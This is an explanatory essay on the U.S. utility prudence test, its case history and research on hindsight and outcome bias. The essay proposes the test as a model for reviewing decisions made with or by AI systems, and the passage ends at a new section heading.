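# Judging AI-Assisted Decisions by What Was Knowable at the Time

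## How utility regulators judge whether a decision was prudent

Utility regulators in the United States use the prudence test to decide whether customers must pay for something their electric, gas or water company has spent money on. They ask what a reasonable manager would have done with the information available at the time, not how the decision turned out. The test is one form of a wider standard, ex ante reasonableness, which limits a reviewer to the information and options that existed at the moment of decision. Utility commissions have used the prudence test in some form for more than a century. It also offers a worked-out model for the newer problem of reviewing decisions that people make with artificial intelligence (AI) systems or leave entirely to them.

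Suppose an electric company expects demand to outgrow its power stations in eight years, about as long as a new station takes to build. Its forecasters, using the best methods of the day, put the chance that the region will need another plant at 80 percent. The plant would cost $800 million. If the demand arrives and the plant has not been built, blackouts and emergency purchases would cost customers $2 billion. The expected cost of not building is therefore 0.8 × $2 billion, or $1.6 billion, twice the price of the plant, so the company builds. Then the region's largest steelworks closes, demand stalls, and the finished plant stands idle. The decision was still a good one given what the company knew. A neighbouring company that built a plant without a forecast, just because its chairman wanted to, would have decided badly even if demand then soared. A regulator who compared only the idle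 plant with the busy one would punish the company that made the better decision.

### Why regulators review a monopoly's spending

Most businesses face no review of this kind. If a bakery buys an oven it does not need, its customers can buy bread elsewhere and its owners bear the loss. Courts mostly leave the managers alone under the "business judgment rule", which protects directors who act in good faith, with due care and on some reasonable basis.

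Customers of a monopoly electric company cannot switch to another supplier. A commission sets the company's prices to cover its operating expenses and pay a return on the capital it has invested (the rate base). If every dollar spent went automatically into rates, managers would have little reason to spend carefully. Scott Hempling, then executive director of the National Regulatory Research Institute (the research arm of the state commissions' national association), described this danger in Power Magazine's *Prudence* as "taking risks with other people's money". But the company must serve everyone in its territory, which means investing years ahead of demand, and investors will not supply the capital if a commission can exclude the cost of any disappointing project from rates.

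When a commission finds that a cost resulted from imprudence, it orders a disallowance, which bars the utility from recovering that cost from customers and leaves shareholders to absorb it. If customers have already paid, the commission orders a refund. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission ordered Xcel Energy to refund $40.6 million plus interest over an outage at the Prairie Island nuclear plant that began in October 2023, when contractors mistakenly cut control cables and took both reactors offline. During the 103-day outage, Xcel bought replacement power on the market and passed the cost to customers through an automatic charge on their bills. The commissioners held the company responsible and rejected its proposals for a much smaller refund. Unlike a fine, a disallowance of this sort is based on the extra cost that the imprudence caused.

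A prudence review differs from a financial audit. An auditor checks whether a company spent money as its books record, while a commission asks whether it should have spent the money. Passing an audit therefore "provides zero defense on prudence", according to *What Is Prudence?*, a set of slides from NASUCA, the association of state utility consumer advocates.

### From a rule about value to a test of decisions

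The word "prudent" entered utility regulation as part of the calculation of fair rates. In October 1914 the Massachusetts public service commission ruled, in a case about the Middlesex and Boston company's rates, that "capital honestly and prudently invested" should normally determine what rate is fair. Rugg (1919), in *Donham v. Public Service Commissioners*, recorded that the commission applied the same rule to the Bay State Street Railway. The commissioners found that investors had honestly and prudently put $39,104,340 into the railway and deserved 6 percent a year on it.

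Justice Louis Brandeis brought the idea national recognition in 1923, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Southwestern Bell*, a dispute over telephone rates in Missouri. Under an 1898 precedent, *Smyth v. Ames*, regulators had to allow a fair return on the present value of a company's property, and one guide to that value was the cost of rebuilding it. Prices had risen steeply during the First World War. Missouri's commission ignored the rise and valued the property at $20.4 million, but the Court's majority thought it was worth at least $25 million.

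Brandeis agreed with the majority that the commission's order could not stand, but he rejected valuation altogether. He argued that estimates of rebuilding costs were guesswork. In one Wisconsin case, two experts, both working for the state, had valued the same street railway at $600,000 and at $1.1 million. He proposed that commissions instead use the amount prudently invested, which they could establish as a fact and which would not change with the price of labour or materials. He explained in a footnote that the term was meant to exclude dishonest, obviously wasteful or imprudent spending, and that commissions could assume every investment reflected reasonable judgment "unless the contrary is shown".

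Brandeis proposed judging an investment as of the time it was made, and his footnote put the initial burden of proof on anyone who challenged it. The majority overturned the commission's refusal to count $174,048.60 in payments to the American Telephone & Telegraph Company, on the ground that a commission is not a company's financial manager and may not substitute its judgment for that of the directors.

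The Court never adopted Brandeis's method of setting rates. Two decisions in the 1940s left commissions free to use any method whose overall result was reasonable. By then, "prudent investment" had failed to settle how to value a utility's property and had begun to serve instead as a test of which costs belonged in the rates. Burns, Poling and colleagues (1985) traced this change in *The Prudent Investment Test in the 1980s*, a study for the National Regulatory Research Institute.

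State commissions seldom used the prudence test for thirty years. Burns and colleagues counted five significant uses between 1944 and 1953, one in the next decade, three in the decade after that, and 42 between 1974 and 1983. Electric companies had ordered large plants, many of them nuclear, based on forecasts of growth that did not happen, and construction costs had gone far over budget. Unfinished construction grew from 8 percent of private electric companies' net plant in 1967 to 36 percent in 1983, so excluding one big project from the rates could now seriously harm a company. Three investigations from the period show how much money was involved. The figures are recommendations or estimates by commission staff or consultants, not final orders.

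| Nuclear plant | Estimated total cost | Part blamed on imprudence or mismanagement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrico Fermi-2, Michigan | $3.075 billion | $365 million | 12% |
| Shoreham, New York | $3.85 billion | $1.55 billion | 40% |
| Zimmer, Ohio | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 52% |

### Only decisions can be prudent

In public arguments about these plants, people often spoke of "the prudence of a nuclear power plant" or of a demand forecast. Burns and colleagues objected that only a decision, or a failure to decide when the situation called for a choice, can be prudent or imprudent. The terms apply to the choice to build the plant or rely on the forecast, not to the plant or forecast itself.

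The distinction matters in practice because a single plant results from many decisions made on different dates. Managers choose its type and size, hire an engineering firm, set up a system for controlling costs, and decide month after month to continue the project. Each decision has its own information set, meaning everything the managers knew or could have learned by reasonable inquiry at the time.

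In the example above, suppose the steelworks announces its closure in the fourth year, when the company has spent half of the $800 million. The decision to start is no less sound, but the company now has to decide whether to continue. It can't recover the $400 million already spent, whichever it chooses. If the chance of needing the plant has fallen to 10 percent, the expected cost of stopping is 0.1 × $2 billion, or $200 million, against $400 million to finish, so a reasonable manager would stop. Several commissions used this reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s and held that a utility could be imprudent for failing to cancel a project that it had been prudent to begin.

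### The four guidelines of 1985

Burns and colleagues used the decisions they reviewed to draw up four guidelines for applying the test: a presumption of prudence, a standard of reasonableness under the circumstances, a ban on hindsight, and a retrospective inquiry into facts. They acknowledged that a given case might not state all four, and that a commission could follow them and still lose in court.

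A commission begins by presuming that the utility acted prudently, partly because a utility makes far more decisions than any commission could examine. Opponents, who may be the commission's own staff or a consumer advocate, can rebut the presumption with substantive evidence that raises a serious doubt, but not with an accusation alone. Burns and colleagues gave two examples of such evidence: a large, unexplained cost overrun, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to license a reactor because of poor quality assurance. Commissions have disagreed about how much evidence is needed. Michigan's once accepted an overrun alone as enough, while Florida's was not persuaded by a comparison with the costs of similar plants elsewhere. Evidence about the particular decisions under challenge is the most likely to suffice.

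At this stage, a commission can legitimately treat a bad outcome as a reason to investigate, but the outcome doesn't establish whether the decision was imprudent. Once the presumption of prudence falls, the utility has to show that its decision was prudent, and the commission needs a standard for judging it.

The standard is reasonableness under the circumstances. In a 1982 case about Boston Edison, the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities asked how "reasonable individuals would have responded to the particular circumstances", given what they knew or reasonably should have known. New York's commission once used a more lenient standard, accepting any decision that had some rational basis, which would catch little except fraud and sheer irrationality. It later abandoned that approach. It also declined to use the business-judgment standard from company law. That standard protects directors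 from personal liability, whereas a rate case decides whether customers should bear a cost.

The care that regulators expect rises with the stakes. In a 1984 case about a nuclear project costing billions of dollars, an administrative law judge at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity sales between states, held that careless methods do not become acceptable because a whole industry uses them. A company therefore cannot establish that it was prudent just by showing that it did no worse than its peers.

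Critics have long complained that "reasonable" is too vague to guide anyone. Hempling asked what a reasonable person would do with a billion-dollar choice among nuclear power, clean coal, transmission lines and measures to reduce demand. He observed that regulators' expectations range from "tolerable" to "excellent", that commissions seldom have engineers to match the utility's own, and that they have little to compare novel projects against. The word is vague on its own, but in a given case the standard gets most of its content from evidence about the period, such as which forecasting methods existed, what warnings had reached the managers, and which alternatives they priced.

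The ban on hindsight follows from the standard, because if only the circumstances at the time count, later events cannot make a decision unreasonable. Burns and colleagues therefore advised commissions not to add any test based on final results, except to overcome the presumption. A commission that uses hindsight risks being reversed in court. At Florida's Crystal River-3 reactor, a hook failed and dropped a 2,000-pound test weight onto nuclear fuel assemblies. The state's commission found the utility imprudent for not having checked the hook, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed the finding because the commission had used hindsight. The case also shows that hindsight can be hard to distinguish from fair review, because a reviewer who knew nothing of the accident could still ask whether a careful operator inspects a hook before hanging that much weight over a reactor's fuel. Experiments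 on hindsight bias suggest that reviewers who accept the ban will still struggle to follow it.

A prudence review is a factual inquiry into the past. Witnesses have to establish what data, tools and options the managers had, and an expert's opinion that the project was a mistake is not enough. Burns and colleagues wrote, for example, that a reviewer should not judge an old decision by running old data through a new computer model if no such model existed then, or if nobody could reasonably have expected the manager to use one.

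Prudence inquiries take a lot of work. For Shoreham, New York's regulators assigned eighteen staff full time and fifteen part time. The team interviewed 49 people and built a microfilm archive of more than 1.5 million pages. Michigan's staff tried to limit the work for Fermi-2 by proceeding in stages. They first considered whether the region had needed the plant, both at the outset and at later reviews. Next they compared its cost with that of similar plants, and they would have stopped there if it had been near or below the average. They then examined individual decisions, concentrating on the few that had mattered most. For each decision they judged imprudent, they had to work out what it had cost. A delay counted only if it fell on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. Such delays accounted for about $122 million of the $365 million that the staff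 wanted to disallow.

The consultants who examined Zimmer used a cruder method. They scored seven activities of middle management, such as planning and procurement, on five functions, from 0 for good to 3 for a failure, and treated an average of 2.0 or more as a sign of mismanagement. All seven activities averaged at least 2.0. One of the five functions was "achievement of meaningful results", so the averages depended partly on the outcome, which a judgment of prudence should exclude. This may have made little difference at Zimmer. The scores for scheduling, for example, were 2, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and leaving out the score for results raises the average only from 2.2 to 2.25. In a closer case, though, that score could have determined whether an activity reached 2.0.

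### One cancelled plant and two verdicts

A dispute over the Pilgrim II nuclear plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts, shows that the test depends closely on who was deciding and what information they had. Boston Edison led the project and owned 59 percent of it, while New England Power owned about 11 percent. Boston Edison cancelled the plant in September 1981, before it had produced any power. The Massachusetts regulator found that uncertainty about the project had become intolerable by 30 June 1980 and that Boston Edison had been imprudent not to cancel by then. It also found that the company's customers should not pay for what it spent after that date.

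New England Power asked FERC for permission to recover its own spending over the same fifteen months. It agreed not to contest the finding against Boston Edison. An administrative law judge ruled against the company, reasoning that it had to bear the consequences of its partner's imprudence because, in a 1972 contract, it had given Boston Edison control of the project and largely given up the right to sue. The commissioners reversed that ruling. They asked instead whether, from July 1980 onward, a reasonable management could have believed that staying in the project served its customers best.

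Rhode Island took the matter to a federal appeals court and lost. *Violet v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Campbell, 1986) stated that regulators must judge an investment by what management "knew, or could have known" when it incurred the costs. An investment in a plant is not imprudent just because the plant never runs. However, some commissions also apply a separate used-and-useful test, under which customers pay only for assets that serve them.

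Campbell found that New England Power's evidence supported the commissioners' conclusion. The company was worried about supplies of imported oil and under federal pressure to move away from it. It forecast strong growth in demand and had already been forced to cancel two nuclear plants of its own. Staying in the project cost about $187,000 a month. The company had also watched the project closely, calling a meeting of the owners when Boston Edison ran into financial trouble and later starting periodic audits.

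So one company was found imprudent for continuing to pay for Pilgrim II during the same months that another was found prudent for doing so. This contrast calls for some caution because different regulators reached the two verdicts, and the court reviewed FERC's under a deferential standard. The court also left open whether a bad contract in 1972 could have made the later costs imprudent, because Rhode Island had little evidence that a better contract would have changed anything. Even so, the result fits the test, since the two companies had different roles and alternatives, and very different sums at risk.

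*Violet* also keeps the restraint of 1923. The FERC standard that Campbell quoted gives utility managers "broad discretion" and asks whether a reasonable management, acting in good faith, would have incurred the cost in the same circumstances. Two managers can therefore make opposite choices and both be prudent. New York's highest court said so explicitly in a later case about insurance money.

The National Fuel Gas Company expected to pay for cleaning up the sites of old gas plants, and in 1999 it reached settlements with its insurers worth about $37 million in cash and future cover. It divided the proceeds among its subsidiaries according to the premiums each had paid, which gave its New York distribution company about 46 percent. By 2006 that subsidiary had incurred 85 percent of the group's cleanup costs, and it asked to raise its rates. The state regulator's staff argued that the subsidiary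 should have received 85 percent of the settlement, a figure nobody could have known in 1999. The commissioners instead chose 64 percent, which was the subsidiary's share of the liabilities estimated in a 1996 report that the parent company had commissioned and knew about.

In *Matter of National Fuel Gas Distribution Corporation v. Public Service Commission*, Graffeo also rejected the lower figure. The 1996 estimates were preliminary and might not have covered every site, and the company had used the report to persuade its insurers to pay. The company could count the premiums exactly. Graffeo wrote that dividing the money by estimated liability might well have been prudent, but that this did not make the other formula imprudent. When more than one course is reasonable, the utility may choose among them. Chief Judge Lippman dissented, stressing that the company knew of the 64 percent estimate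 when it divided the money. The majority and the dissent both excluded hindsight, but they disagreed about how wide the range of reasonable choices was and how much a court should defer to the commissioners in setting that range.

### Who has to prove what

Lawyers distinguish two burdens here. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence, and it can pass back and forth during a case. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence is inconclusive, and it usually stays with one party throughout. In a rate case that party is normally the utility, because it is the one asking for money. Where a commission applies the presumption of prudence, a challenge runs as follows:

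1. The utility asks to recover a cost. It does not yet have to defend the decisions behind it.
2. A challenger produces evidence of imprudence. If the evidence raises no serious doubt, the cost goes into the rates.
3. If it does, the utility must produce evidence that a reasonable manager could have made the same decision.
4. The commission weighs everything it has heard. If it remains unpersuaded either way, the utility loses.

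National Fuel won at the second step. The regulator's staff had called one witness on the point, an accountant, and the court found the testimony insufficient to shift the burden.

The presumption is the least settled of the four guidelines, as a recent Ohio ruling shows. *In re OVEC Generation Purchase Rider Audits Required by R.C. 4928.148* (Shanahan, 2026), a unanimous Ohio Supreme Court decision, concerned two old coal-fired power stations that several utilities own through the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation. Environmental and manufacturers' groups wanted the state's commission to exclude almost $115 million that three of the utilities had charged their customers for 2020. Their main complaint was that most of the generating units ran on a "must-run" basis, producing power whether or not the market price covered the cost of fuel.

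Ohio's commission had followed the four guidelines of 1985 by name since 1986. Shanahan kept three of them but not the presumption of prudence, which conflicted with the court's earlier decisions. A prudent decision is still what a reasonable person would have done in light of conditions that were known or reasonably should have been known, and the commission must establish this by a factual inquiry without hindsight. In 2012, the court had ruled on Duke Energy's request for about $30.7 million in repair costs after Hurricane Ike, of which the commission had allowed only about half. The court said that Duke had "to prove a positive point" and that doubtful evidence counted against it. A utility in Ohio therefore has to make its case from the start, whereas one in New York keeps its money unless someone can raise a real doubt.

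The three utilities still won, because the commission had examined their evidence as well as presuming in their favour. Witnesses testified that starting and stopping coal units is costly and wears out equipment designed to run continuously. The owners had also switched most of the units to market-based operation from April to June 2020, when the pandemic disrupted demand in ways the auditor called unforeseeable. Shanahan also corrected the commission's reasoning that no single utility could be imprudent over the must-run policy because each had only one vote on the committee that set it. The court held that Ohio's statute required a review of each company's own actions, even where the company lacked final control.

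### AI-assisted and AI-agent decisions

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after using an AI system's output, such as when a planner approves a power plant based on an AI system's demand forecast. An AI-agent decision is an action that an AI system chooses and carries out without a person approving that particular action, such as when it buys replacement power on its own.

The prudence test might carry over to both because their reviewers will often be in the same position as a utility commission. They will already know the result, and the people who bear the consequences will have had no say in the choice. But commissions developed the test for human managers, whose knowledge and options an investigator can reconstruct from files and interviews. It is less obvious what an AI system, or the organisation using it, "knew, or could have known".

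## Hindsight bias and what a bad outcome can fairly show

Commissioners who accept the ban on hindsight still know how a decision turned out when they judge it. That knowledge can affect them in three ways, which people often confuse. In the example of the idle power plant, the company built the plant because its forecasters put the chance of needing it at 80 percent. One reviewer, knowing that the steelworks closed, feels that anyone could have seen this coming and that the true figure was nearer 50 percent. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. A second reviewer accepts the 80 percent but still thinks less of the managers because the plant is idle. This is outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when one agrees with the original estimate of its risks. A third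 reviewer, who has not yet seen the forecast, takes the idle plant as a sign that the forecasters may have been careless and asks for the file. This is a legitimate use of an outcome as evidence and need not involve any bias.

### The original experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff introduced the standard way of measuring hindsight bias. His *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) compared people who knew how an event had ended with people who did not. The online essay *Hindsight bias* describes one version, which it credits to a companion paper. Students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and gave the probability they would have predicted for each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups were each told that a different outcome had really happened, so most of them were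 told something false. A fifth group was not told the result.

Fischhoff found that people rated an outcome as more probable when they were told it had happened, whether or not it was likely or true. Being told the outcome also changed which facts in the account they thought mattered. Later researchers built on this second finding to explain the bias. They proposed that people fit the outcome into a causal story, giving more weight to the facts that point towards it and less to the others.

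Hindsight bias is real but smaller than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. A review of 122 studies found a "small" effect, and a later review of 95 studies found a "small to medium" one. The earlier review estimated that hindsight bias would change the decisions of at most 27 percent of people.

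Jonathan Baron and John Hershey identified outcome bias in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). They described other people's medical decisions and gambles to undergraduates, along with the results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, so the result gave them no further evidence about the choice. They still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well, although those asked whether outcomes should count thought they should not.

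*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, gives an example with indisputable odds. A father who manages his children's savings bets half the money on black at roulette. He has a 52.6 percent chance of losing when he places the bet, and the result doesn't change that, so a judge who finds the bet more prudent after a win is showing outcome bias.

### Judging a flood before and after it happens

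Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how hindsight affects the kind of question that courts and commissions have to answer. They split 76 Stanford undergraduates into three groups and showed each a half-hour slide show about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The river usually froze in winter, so the bridge needed no operator for river traffic then. But ice or debris could catch under the bridge and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising it. A winter operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage.

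One group acted as a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The other two acted as jurors in a lawsuit. They heard that the city had decided not to hire one, that a barge had broken loose and jammed under the bridge with the ice, and that the flood had damaged a bakery. All three groups received almost the same evidence from six witnesses.

Everyone applied the rule Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Since the operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million in damage, the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent a year. The trial judge told the jurors to estimate that chance from what the city could have known when it decided.

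The evidence was mixed. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years but had never risen to the height of the new bridge. The current dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired one remembered four or five in 40 years.

Nineteen of the 25 committee members (76 percent) chose not to hire the operator, yet 29 of the 51 jurors (56.9 percent) held the city liable for making the same choice.

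One of the two juries also heard warnings about hindsight. The judge asked its members at the start to consider how events could have turned out differently, and reminded them at the end that "hindsight vision is always 20/20". The defence lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had occurred. Of these jurors, 56.0 percent held the city liable, compared with 57.7 percent of those who heard no warning.

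The experiment has limits, most of which Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged. The participants were students who decided alone rather than deliberating as a jury. They were not told that the plaintiff had the burden of proof, an instruction that might have helped the city. Unlike a planning meeting, a trial also invites people to assign blame. The jurors did give higher estimates of the flood's probability, which is consistent with hindsight bias. But among people who favoured the operator, the average estimate was about 16 percent on the committee and 18 percent on the juries, a difference too small to be significant. Some jurors may have chosen a verdict first and then a probability to match, in which case part of the gap was outcome bias. The committee may also have underestimated the risk of a flood that had not yet happened. Even then, courts would hold managers to a harsher standard than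 reasonable people apply beforehand.

Reid Hastie and colleagues found an equally large gap in 1999, in an experiment described in The Jury Expert. Participants considered a railway that was under an order to stop running trains. Of those who judged the case before any accident, 33 percent thought the railway should not operate. Others were told that it had kept running and that a train had crashed and spilled toxic material, and 67 percent of them condemned its conduct. The average estimated probability of an accident was 0.34 in the first group and 0.59 in the second.

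Both were close cases, in which a moderate shift in opinion can change the majority. *Hindsight Evidence* points out that outcomes mattered less where people largely agreed beforehand. In one study of a police search, 92 percent of participants sided with the man whose home the police had searched if they didn't know the result or knew that the police had found nothing. The share was 83 percent among those who knew that the police had found incriminating evidence. In another, 9 percent found a therapist negligent without knowing what a dangerous patient later did, and 24 percent did after learning that the patient had been violent. Hindsight seldom turns an easy case into a close one, but few prudence cases that reach a full hearing are easy.

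### Whether professional judges do better

Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 article by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case and told only some of them the outcome. Those who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable, and so found negligence more often. The judges had an average age of 31 and no more than eight years of trial experience.

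The American studies that *Hindsight Evidence* reviews have less consistent results. When judges considered the railway case, 15 percent objected to the railway's operations beforehand and 25 percent afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a study of 900 state and federal judges, knowing what a police search had found did not affect whether they thought the police had probable cause for it. But federal magistrate judges who learned how an appeal had ended overestimated how well they could have predicted the result. Administrative law judges, who also hear many utility cases, were more likely to find that a store had wrongly detained a Black teenager when he turned out to have no stolen goods.

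Judges may do better on police searches because they have detailed precedents to apply, whereas they must judge foreseeability by their own sense of what was likely. If so, prudence reviews are more vulnerable to hindsight bias than search rulings, since "reasonable under the circumstances" gives a reviewer few fixed rules. Simply thinking harder will not help much. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argued that hindsight bias comes from careful causal reasoning, and that people escape it only by working out how the same facts could have led to a different outcome.

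### Remedies for human reviewers

The simplest remedy for hindsight bias is a warning, but most warnings have failed. Besides the one in the Duluth experiment, Conklin's *I Knew It All Along* (2022) lists two that did not work, an instruction to avoid hindsight in a patent case and a description of the bias for jurors judging an auditor. A longer version for the jurors judging the auditor did work. It explained what the auditor could not have known and called using that information "inappropriate and unfair".

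Conklin suspected that these warnings came too late, after jurors had learned the outcome. He recruited 132 people online and gave each a short account of either a prank that caused a heart attack or a political rally that led to two killings. Half of them first read a warning that people overestimate how likely an event was once they know it happened. On average, they put the likelihood of injury at 41.9 percent, compared with 56.0 percent for the rest.

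This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that early warnings eliminate the bias. Conklin had no group that judged the cases without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell whether 41.9 percent is about right, still too high or now too low. He also compared an early warning with no warning, rather than with a late one, so the benefit may have come from the warning's wording as much as its timing.

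A lawyer's argument can also reduce hindsight bias. In an experiment by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington, 29 percent of participants judging in advance thought a board's decision negligent, compared with 57 percent in hindsight. The hindsight figure fell to 37 percent when the defence lawyer urged jurors not to become "Monday-morning quarterbacks". In the auditor study, jurors showed almost no hindsight bias after learning that a finding of negligence could bring heavy fines or expulsion from the profession. However, learning about the penalties may just make people more lenient, which would help careless auditors as much as careful ones.

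Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, compared three other remedies in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, a strawberry farmer, Ms. Russel, houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides against flood barriers this year and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other an unforeseen storm floods the houses and kills a worker and two children. Readers of the second ending thought a flood had been more likely than readers of the first did, and they judged her more negligent and more deserving of blame and punishment.

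The remedies were to have people estimate the flood's probability before learning the ending, to show them both possible endings before saying which had happened, and to tell them an expert had put the chance of a flood at 5 percent. The table gives the gap in answers between the two endings, first without each remedy and then with it, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary).

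| Remedy | Negligence | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the probability first | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.70 → 0.56 | 1.18 → 0.83 |
| Seeing both possible endings | 0.60 → 0.12 | 0.94 → 0.48 | 1.22 → 0.44 |
| Hearing an expert's probability | 0.61 → 0.28 | 0.70 → 0.38 | 1.18 → 0.63 |

Kneer and Skoczen concluded that the expert's figure worked best, because it made people's probability estimates nearly the same for both endings. But showing people both endings worked at least as well for judgments of negligence and punishment. No remedy removed the outcome's effect on punishment. When participants compared a lucky and an unlucky farmer side by side, about 80 percent gave the two nearly the same probabilities and the same negligence ratings, but only about half gave them the same punishment. Many people seem to believe that worse results deserve heavier penalties. A commission therefore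 has good reason to settle whether a decision was prudent before it discusses how much money to disallow.

Hindsight may also bias an expert's figure, because the expert may know what happened. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggested giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had at the time. This would be hard to arrange for a famous accident, but many disputed utility costs never make the news.

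Reviewers who already know the outcome may still be able to set it aside if someone puts the question differently. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 people short scenarios, such as an attempt to influence a hurricane with chemicals. When a scenario stated what had happened, participants gave that outcome an average probability of 58.9 percent. When they reread the scenario without the outcome and answered again, the average fell to 49.2 percent, almost identical to the 49.8 percent they gave for scenarios whose outcomes they had not learned. Two weeks later, their estimates still resembled whichever answer they had given last. A reviewer might therefore benefit from writing down a judgment based on a file that omits the outcome, although the outcome of a brief scenario is much easier to set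 aside than that of a power plant case that has been in the newspapers for years.

A more drastic remedy is to split a trial, so that jurors decide on liability before hearing about the damage. Matt Groebe tested this with the Duluth materials in The Jury Expert. Of the participants who judged in advance, 41 percent wanted to require an operator. In an ordinary trial 95 percent held the city liable, but only 54 percent did so in a split trial, where jurors knew there had been a flood but not how bad it was. The gap between 41 and 54 percent was not statistically significant, so Groebe concluded that splitting the trial had eliminated the bias. But an experiment can easily miss a gap of that size, so it is safer to conclude that splitting the trial reduced the bias.

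The three groups' estimates of the flood's probability did not differ significantly. The details of the damage changed the verdict without making the flood seem more predictable, which looks more like outcome bias than hindsight bias. In a second experiment, Groebe had jurors in a split trial imagine either a typical flood or a severe one before they decided. The city was held liable by 52 percent of those who imagined a typical flood and 76 percent of those who imagined a severe one.

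### What a bad outcome can tell a reviewer

All these remedies assume that a reviewer should give the outcome no weight. *Hindsight Evidence* argues that this throws away information. Bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do, so a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much. Suppose that 10 percent of a company's decisions are careless, that careless decisions end badly 30 percent of the time, and that careful ones end badly 5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 decisions:

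- 100 are careless, and 30 of them end badly.
- 900 are careful, and 45 of them end badly.

Of the 75 decisions that end badly, 30 were careless, which is 40 percent. A reviewer who knows only that a decision ended badly should therefore raise the chance that it was careless from 10 percent to 40 percent. The same calculation in terms of odds is:

odds after the outcome = odds before × (chance of a bad outcome if careless ÷ chance if careful)

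= 1/9 × (0.30 ÷ 0.05) = 6/9, or 2 to 3

The ratio in brackets, here 6, measures the strength of the evidence. If careless and careful decisions ended badly equally often, the ratio would be 1 and a reviewer could learn nothing from the outcome about whether the decision was careless.

*Hindsight Evidence* sets an important limit on the argument. An outcome can help to establish facts, such as how high a risk was or what a manager saw, but not whether a known risk was worth taking. Someone who knows the odds at roulette learns nothing about the father's prudence from where the ball lands. An outcome is evidence that a manager estimated a risk unreasonably only if it suggests that the estimate was wrong, and the error in turn suggests that the estimate was unreasonable. The dropped weight at Crystal River-3 is good evidence that the hook was weaker than the operators assumed, but much poorer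 evidence that a careful operator would have discovered the weakness.

### Whether this conflicts with the ban on hindsight

The argument is compatible with a ban that only prevents later events from changing the standard. Under that ban, the outcome can serve only as evidence of what the manager knew or could have known. The argument conflicts with a stricter ban that excludes the outcome from the hearing.

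A federal appeals court adopted the stricter version in *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988). A police officer shot a driver who, by the officer's account, reached quickly into his coat as if for a weapon. The jury heard that the driver was unarmed and awarded his family more than $1.6 million. The court ordered a new trial, holding that jurors must not know more than the officer did when he fired. The dissenting judges replied that an unarmed man is less likely to move as though he were drawing a gun, so the missing weapon bore on what the officer had seen and whether to believe him. *Hindsight Evidence* agrees with the dissent. By the same reasoning, when a utility's managers testify that they inspected a part that later broke, the break bears on whether to believe them.

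Burns and colleagues recommended letting a bad outcome help overcome the presumption of prudence but not decide the case, and this compromise works well in the example above. A 40 percent chance of carelessness is surely enough to raise a serious doubt, but a commission that disallowed costs because of the outcome alone would be wrong 60 percent of the time. The forecasts, minutes and inspection logs give investigators better evidence than the outcome does. If these records show exactly what the managers knew and did, the outcome adds no further evidence about whether they were careless.

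The compromise works less well when the file is missing or thin, because the outcome may then be the best evidence available. Courts have long accepted this for some accidents under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). A surgical team that leaves a sponge inside a patient has almost certainly been careless, and a jury may find so without knowing exactly what went wrong. Suppose that careless work leads to a certain accident 3 percent of the time and careful work only 0.1 percent of the time. Even if just 10 percent of work is careless, there is a 77 percent chance that the work behind any such accident was careless. A commission that drew no conclusion from the accident would reward the company for having no records.

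In practice, the burden of persuasion solves part of this problem. Once the presumption no longer applies, a utility that cannot explain its decision loses, so a bad outcome and the lack of an explanation can together decide the case. *Hindsight Evidence* identifies a benefit: the threat of losing may "smoke out" better evidence from the side that holds it. But the burden can also penalise a company that decided carefully and kept poor notes.

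A commission that investigates only failures will also miss the careless decisions that end well, which in the example are 70 out of 100. Managers would learn that carelessness usually goes unnoticed, while 45 careful decisions would be investigated. The commission therefore has to select some decisions for other reasons, such as the size of the sum at stake or a random draw. When someone makes many similar decisions, as an AI system may, the error rate over all of them is also much stronger evidence than any single outcome.

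Bayes' rule does not protect reviewers from hindsight bias either. A commission rarely has statistics on how often careful decisions fail, so its members will estimate the rate after learning of a failure. If hindsight lowers their estimate from 5 percent to 1 percent, the calculated chance of carelessness rises from 40 percent to 77 percent. They may also count the outcome twice, by assuming that any case before them probably involved a careless decision and then treating the failure as new evidence. A commission can reduce both risks by asking someone who has seen only the original file to estimate how often a careful decision of that kind goes wrong.

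## What counts as knowable when a decision is made

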